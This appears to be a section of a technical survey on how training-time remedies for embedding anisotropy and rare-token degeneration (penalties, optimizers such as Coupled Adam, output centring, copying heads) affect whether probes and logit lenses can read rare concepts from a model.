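A developer who is still training a model can change its vectors instead of correcting readings afterwards. Researchers have proposed penalties, optimizers and new layers that do this, but mostly to lower the loss or keep training stable. We usually have to work out what a method changes to judge whether it also helps a lens or a probe.

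### Penalties on the shape of the token vectors

Cosine regularisation, which Gao and colleagues proposed together with their account of the cone, adds the average cosine between token vectors to the prediction loss:

$$L_{\cos}=L+\frac{\lambda}{V^2}\sum_v\sum_{w\neq v}\hat u_v\cdot\hat u_w ,$$

where $\hat u_v$ is the row of token $v$ scaled to length 1. Apart from a constant, this average is the squared length of the mean of the scaled rows. If half of the vocabulary pointed north and the other half south, the penalty would be at its minimum, even though all the tokens in each half had the same direction. Training can therefore satisfy the penalty by removing the common shift, without separating one rare token from another.

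Spectrum control acts on the singular values $\sigma_k$ of the token matrix, which measure how large the matrix is along each of its main directions. In its general form, it adds a penalty such as

$$\lambda\sum_k(\sigma_k-\tau_k)^2 ,$$

where the targets $\tau_k$ fall off more slowly than singular values normally do. This makes the vectors use more directions, but it contains no information about what any token means.

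Yu and colleagues list published BLEU scores for both penalties alongside scores for their own method, adaptive gradient gating. BLEU measures overlap with human translations, and the task is English–German translation with 4.5 million sentence pairs.

| Method | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 27.30 | 28.40 |
| Cosine regularisation | 28.38 | 28.94 |
| Spectrum control | 28.45 | 29.32 |
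| Adaptive gradient gating | 28.70 | 29.81 |

The scores come from different papers, so some of the differences may reflect other details of training.

A stricter option is to fix the length of every token vector, as the nGPT architecture does by keeping embeddings at length 1. The logit then depends on the angle and a learned scale:

$$z_v=s_v\cos\theta_v .$$

A lens that leaves out $s_v$ would no longer favour tokens with long rows. But vectors of length 1 can still form a narrow cone, and a rare token's vector can still point in the wrong direction.

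### Whether a more even spread helps

In the most extensive recent test, *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations*, Meyer and Buys (2026) first measured final-layer states for 30 languages in nine open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. States from languages with less training text had higher cosine similarities to one another. The rank correlation between the amount of text and the average cosine similarity was −0.95 in Llama 3.1 8B but only −0.25 in Gemma 3 12B.

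They then trained each model further on ten African languages, one at a time, with and without a penalty. One penalty was cosine regularisation, applied to final-layer states instead of token vectors. The other, I-STAR, was

$$\lambda\,(1-\text{IsoScore}^\star),$$

where IsoScore* measures how evenly the variance of the states is spread over all directions, regardless of their mean. Both penalties changed what they targeted, but the cosine penalty did not raise IsoScore. The two measures capture different things, so a claim about "isotropy" based on one of them may not hold for the other.

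The table shows average scores on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for the five larger models.

| Model | Further training only | With cosine penalty | With I-STAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 23.7 | 23.6 | 23.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 25.9 | 26.3 | 25.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.0 | 25.1 | 24.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 25.2 | 25.3 | 25.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 36.3 | 36.4 | 36.2 |

In Qwen3 8B, the cosine penalty lowered the average cosine by 0.69, on a scale that usually runs from 0 to 1, but the task score rose by only 0.1 points. The crowded states may therefore be mostly a result of having little text, rather than the reason these models do poorly. The penalty also hardly affected the geometry of other layers, so it would probably make little difference to a probe in a middle layer.

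Meyer and Buys cite earlier studies in which reducing degeneration improved performance and others in which it had no effect or did harm. In one of them, Rudman and Eickhoff got better fine-tuning results when they used I-STAR with the opposite sign, to make states less evenly spread. Meyer and Buys tried this too and found no benefit. Reducing degeneration could plausibly do harm because some uneven directions hold the default preference for frequent words, which a model needs.

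Zhang, Li and Okumura (2024), in *Reconsidering Degeneration of Token Embeddings with Definitions for Encoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, subtracted the mean and removed the ten strongest directions from the token embeddings of two older models, RoBERTa-base and BART-large, before fine-tuning the models. The embeddings became more isotropic, or more evenly spread across directions, but average scores on a set of language understanding tasks fell from 88.0 to 87.6 for RoBERTa and from 90.3 to 89.7 for BART. This method deletes part of what the embeddings contain, so other ways of making them more isotropic might not lower scores.

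### Treating rare tokens differently

Adaptive gradient gating starts from the finding that rare tokens' rows suffer most from the pushes they receive in contexts where the next token is common. Yu and colleagues count how often each token occurred during the last $K$ training steps, where $K$ is the number of steps in one pass through the data. If token $v$ occurred $a_v$ times and $a_v/K$ is below a threshold, the token counts as rare. Under plain gradient descent, its row then changes by

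$$\Delta u_v=\eta\Big[\sum_{\text{target is }v}(1-p_v)\hat h\;-\;g_v\!\!\sum_{\text{target is not rare}}\!\!p_v\hat h\;-\;g'_v\!\!\sum_{\text{target is another rare token}}\!\!p_v\hat h\Big],$$

with gates

$$g_v=\frac{a_v}{K},\qquad g'_v=\min\!\Big(\frac{a_v}{\bar a},\,1\Big),$$

where $\bar a$ is the average count among rare tokens. A token that occurred 20 times in 10,000 steps has $g_v=0.002$, so only 0.2% of each push from a common context gets through. The rest of the network trains on the ordinary gradient.

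The experiment used a model with the architecture of GPT-2 medium, trained on WikiText-103 (about 103 million words). Perplexity on rare tokens fell from 438.67 to 75.39, while total perplexity stayed at 15.51. This is the largest reported gain on rare tokens among these methods, but it may not all come from the model learning better when to use them. Weakening the pushes while leaving the pull intact raises a token's probability in every context. If nothing else changed, that probability would settle at about $1/g_v$ times the token's true frequency, which is 500 times too high in the example.

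The rest of the network counteracts this, but the gated model still seems to overestimate rare tokens. It ranked 345 different rare tokens first somewhere in the test text, which contains only 300, while the ordinary model ranked 91 first. Perplexity on frequent tokens also rose slightly, from 13.30 to 13.35, which would cancel the gain on rare tokens in the total. In a lens, a general rise in a token's probability gives it a higher default score, which makes the token more visible but its appearance no more informative.

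The directions of the vectors did improve. The rank correlation between the vectors' cosine similarities and human ratings of word similarity rose from 0.34 to 0.55 on MEN, a general benchmark, but only from 0.32 to 0.36 on a benchmark of rare words.

*FRAGE* (2018) uses adversarial training instead. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, a second network tries to tell from a vector whether the word is popular or rare. The language model is trained to make this difficult, which amounts to minimising

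$$L-\lambda L_D ,$$

where $L_D$ is the second network's own loss. If this succeeds, frequency no longer separates the vectors into regions. A rare word's vector could still end up among the wrong common words, because fooling the second network does not require the right meaning.

Zhang and colleagues supply meaning from a dictionary. They write a sentence containing a word and its definition, hide some of the word's tokens, and train a copy of the model to predict the hidden tokens' embeddings. With $e_k$ for the existing embedding of hidden token $k$ and $\tilde e_k$ for the prediction, the loss is the average of

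$$\lVert e_k-\tilde e_k\rVert^2$$

over about 1.46 million definitions, mostly from Wiktionary. The predictions then replace the embeddings of low-frequency tokens before fine-tuning. A token that occurs in several words keeps the first replacement it receives, so a shared fragment may take on the meaning of only one of them.

The average score on the language understanding tasks rose from 88.0 to 88.3 for RoBERTa and from 90.3 to 90.5 for BART. BART's summaries of news articles improved more when the reference summaries contained many rare tokens. On 65 such articles, a measure of overlap with the reference rose from 32.19 to 33.44. Better input embeddings give a probe a better starting point, so this approach might help a monitor recognise a rare chemical name in a user's message. However, the method relies on models that fill in hidden words, and Zhang and colleagues expect it to be hard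 to apply directly to models that only read from left to right.

### Changing the optimizer

Coupled Adam replaces each token's second moment $s_v$ with the average over the vocabulary:

$$\Delta u_v=-\eta\,\frac{m_v}{\sqrt{\bar s}+\epsilon},\qquad \bar s=\frac1V\sum_w s_w .$$

Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk use Coupled Adam only for token vectors and train everything else with standard Adam. Coupled Adam removes most of the shift that the token vectors have in common, but its effect on prediction depends on how long a model trains.

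| Parameters | Training tokens | Loss, Adam | Loss, Coupled Adam | Task accuracy, Adam | Task accuracy, Coupled Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 20 billion | 3.03 | 2.97 | 34.6% | 35.0% |
| 760 million | 20 billion | 2.68 | 2.65 | 38.5% | 39.2% |
| 1.3 billion | 26 billion | 2.433 | 2.448 | 40.2% | 39.6% |
| 1.3 billion | 105 billion | 2.278 | 2.277 | 44.6% | 44.7% |
| 2.6 billion | 52 billion | 2.257 | 2.273 | 45.1% | 44.1% |
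| 2.6 billion | 210 billion | 2.131 | 2.129 | 49.0% | 49.2% |

The two larger models did slightly worse with Coupled Adam when trained on roughly the amount of text that makes best use of their compute, and about equally well with four times as much. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk ran each of these experiments only once, so the differences with the larger amount of text are too small to count as gains. Commercial models usually train for even longer, which is more favourable to Coupled Adam.

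Correlations with human ratings of word similarity rose in every run, for example from 0.54 to 0.67 in the 2.6-billion-parameter model trained on 210 billion tokens. One of the four benchmarks consists of rare words, but the paper's main results give only the average across all four.

Coupled Adam may also have a drawback for rare tokens. Standard Adam takes larger steps for rare tokens, which cause the shift but may also help the model learn a token's row from few examples. Kar cites work by Kunstner and colleagues in which gradient descent, which lacks such steps, made slower progress on rare classes.

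A lens might also list rare tokens less often in a model trained with Coupled Adam, because their vectors tend to be shorter than those of frequent tokens. In the 2.6-billion-parameter model, Coupled Adam changed the correlation between a token's frequency and the length of its vector from −0.52 to +0.69, although the few most frequent tokens can dominate such a correlation.

The bias against rare tokens that Kar describes depends on $\kappa=(1-\beta_2)/(qB)$, which suggests simpler changes to training. Raising $\beta_2$ from 0.95 to 0.999 divides $\kappa$ by 50, and doubling the batch size halves it. Training could also use AMSGrad or Coupled Adam for the output layer, or SGD for that layer's bias terms. In a simulation with 5,000 tokens and no context, SGD, AMSGrad and Coupled Adam each kept the average error for tokens with $\kappa\geq1$ to about 4% to 5% of their proper probability. Kar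 does not show that Muon or Shampoo avoid this bias.

SGD can also train all the token vectors, but it needs careful tuning. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk had to increase its learning rate by a factor of 300 to 400. With that change, the 125-million-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens reached a loss of 3.00, between the losses for Coupled Adam and standard Adam.

Removing Kar's bias would matter less for a lens than the bias's size suggests, because a bias that lowers a token's score equally in every context changes only the token's default score, which a reader can subtract afterwards. Removing it matters more for what the model writes and for estimates of how often the model will produce a rare word.

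### Centring the unembedding during training

Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026), in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, remove the common shift directly by subtracting the mean row after every training step:

$$u_v\leftarrow u_v-\bar u .$$

A softer version adds the penalty $\lambda\lVert\bar u\rVert^2$ to the loss, with $\lambda=10^{-4}$, to stop logits from growing so large that rounding errors destabilize training.

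They trained models with 16 to 221 million parameters on 13.1 billion tokens, using seven learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3, and measured how far the loss rose on average above its best value. For the largest untied model, this figure was 0.412 without any remedy, 0.061 with centring and 0.056 with the softer version. The most common existing remedy, z-loss, gave 0.109. It penalises

$$\lambda\Big(\log\sum_v e^{z_v}\Big)^2 ,$$

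which does almost nothing to a single very negative logit, because such a token contributes almost nothing to the sum. Z-loss therefore gives little protection to a rare token whose score keeps falling. Another remedy, logit soft-capping, replaces each logit with $c\tanh(z_v/c)$, typically with $c=30$. This limits how low a score can go but keeps the order of the tokens.

In an untied model without weight decay, centring the output embeddings affects neither the predictions nor the other parameters, so it cannot teach the model anything about a rare concept. It changes the cosines between states and token vectors, but someone reading the model's internals can get the same effect by centring the matrix after training. The practical benefit is that training is less likely to fail. In a tied model, centring also moves the input embeddings, so it can change what later layers compute.

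### New input and output layers

A rare token's input embedding is poor mainly because it is trained only on occurrences of that token. *Kronecker Embeddings* avoids this by computing each embedding from the token's spelling. A fixed code records the byte at each position in the token, and one learned matrix, shared by the whole vocabulary, turns the code into a vector. Every token in the training text helps train that matrix.

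A 124-million-parameter model with the spelling code, trained on 2.5 billion tokens, had a validation loss 2.5% lower than the baseline's, averaged over three runs. Part of this gain may come from untying the embeddings, because the baseline had tied embeddings while the new model needed a separate output matrix.

The new model was also less sensitive to spelling mistakes. After a one-character error in the prompt, its top prediction stayed the same in 55.5% of 110 cases, compared with 47.3% for the baseline. This could help a probe with misspelled names of dangerous substances. But words with similar spellings, such as "nation" and "notion", now start with similar vectors that later layers have to separate. This would be hard for chemical names, which often differ by only a few letters. The output matrix is still learned separately for each token, so a lens would have the same problems as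 before.

A copying head changes the output side. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, found that about 60% of tokens in a common training corpus had already appeared within the preceding context of about 4,000 tokens. Their models can predict such a token by pointing to its earlier position:

$$p(v)=(1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{LM}}(v)+\lambda\sum_{\tau:\,x_\tau=v}\alpha_\tau .$$

Here $p_{\text{LM}}$ is the ordinary softmax distribution, $\alpha_\tau$ is the weight on position $\tau$, and $\lambda$ is the share of the prediction that comes from copying. The model computes the weights by comparing its current state with earlier ones, as in attention. It sets $\lambda$ by scoring a special copy entry in the vocabulary, and the copying head can go unused if nothing in the text is suitable.

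Models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, trained on up to 200 billion tokens, had lower perplexity with the extra copying head. At 1.7 billion parameters, average task accuracy rose by 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points. When Godey and Artzi stopped the head from sending gradients to earlier layers, most of the benefit disappeared. Models that read and write single bytes, whose output layer has no bottleneck, did not benefit. The head therefore seems to help mainly by giving earlier layers a better training signal, which might also improve the states that a probe reads.

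Copying creates a new way for a lens to miss a token. A model that is about to repeat a toxin's name may raise only the score of the copy entry, so the name may not appear in the lens's list. A reader would also have to check which earlier position the copying head points to.

Copying also changes how the unembedding learns. Leaving aside the effect through $\lambda$, the gradient on the ordinary logits at a position with target $t$ becomes

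$$r\,(p_{\text{LM}}(v)-y_v),\qquad r=\frac{(1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{LM}}(t)}{p(t)} .$$

If the copying head already predicts the target well, $r$ is small and the rows hardly change. A rare word that occurs ten times in one document would then train its row mainly at its first mention. This leaves fewer useful examples, but in those that remain the model has to infer the word from its meaning, and a lens needs a row that responds to that meaning. It is an open question whether the loss of examples or the greater relevance of the remaining ones has the stronger effect.

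A mixture of softmaxes, the method with which Yang and colleagues lifted the rank limit, combines several final states:

$$p(v)=\sum_k \pi_k\,\mathrm{softmax}\big(U\hat h^{(k)}\big)_v .$$

All the components use the same rows, so a rare token with a meaningless row gains little. A lens is also harder to define because the model no longer has a single final state.

### Judging a remedy by what a reader sees

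Zhang and colleagues also tested their dictionary method on internal states. After fine-tuning BART on news articles, they froze it and trained a classifier on its last-layer states to label each input word as a number below 1,000, a number above 1,000 or neither. They tested the classifier on 156 rare tokens, half of them numeric. The table shows its accuracy and the isotropy of the rare tokens' embeddings before fine-tuning. Isotropy measures how evenly the embeddings are spread across directions, and 1 is perfectly even.

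| Embeddings | Isotropy of rare tokens | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.515 | 96.4% |
| Mean and ten strongest directions removed | 0.731 | 84.8% |
| Rebuilt from definitions | 0.603 | 98.3% |

The most evenly spread embeddings gave the worst readings, with roughly 18 more errors than the original embeddings. This is the most direct evidence here that developers should not use isotropy, the evenness of that spread, to judge how readable concepts are. The gain from definitions is much weaker evidence because it is about three tokens. Zhang and colleagues had also added definitions specifically for numbers and named entities, so the test suited their method. Telling numbers from other words is also far easier than recognising a nerve agent.

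The papers on the other remedies evaluate them by loss, stability, task scores or the geometry of the vectors, and none of these measures can replace testing how well rare concepts can be read from a model's internals. Better predictions of common words can lower the loss while a toxin's row remains useless, and word similarity scores can rise because a shift has disappeared. A direct test would train the same probe and fit the same lens on a model with the remedy and one without it, then compare how many cases of a rare concept the probe and lens miss on each model at the same false-alarm rate. Testing the copying head this way would not require training a language model, because Godey and Artzi have published their checkpoints.
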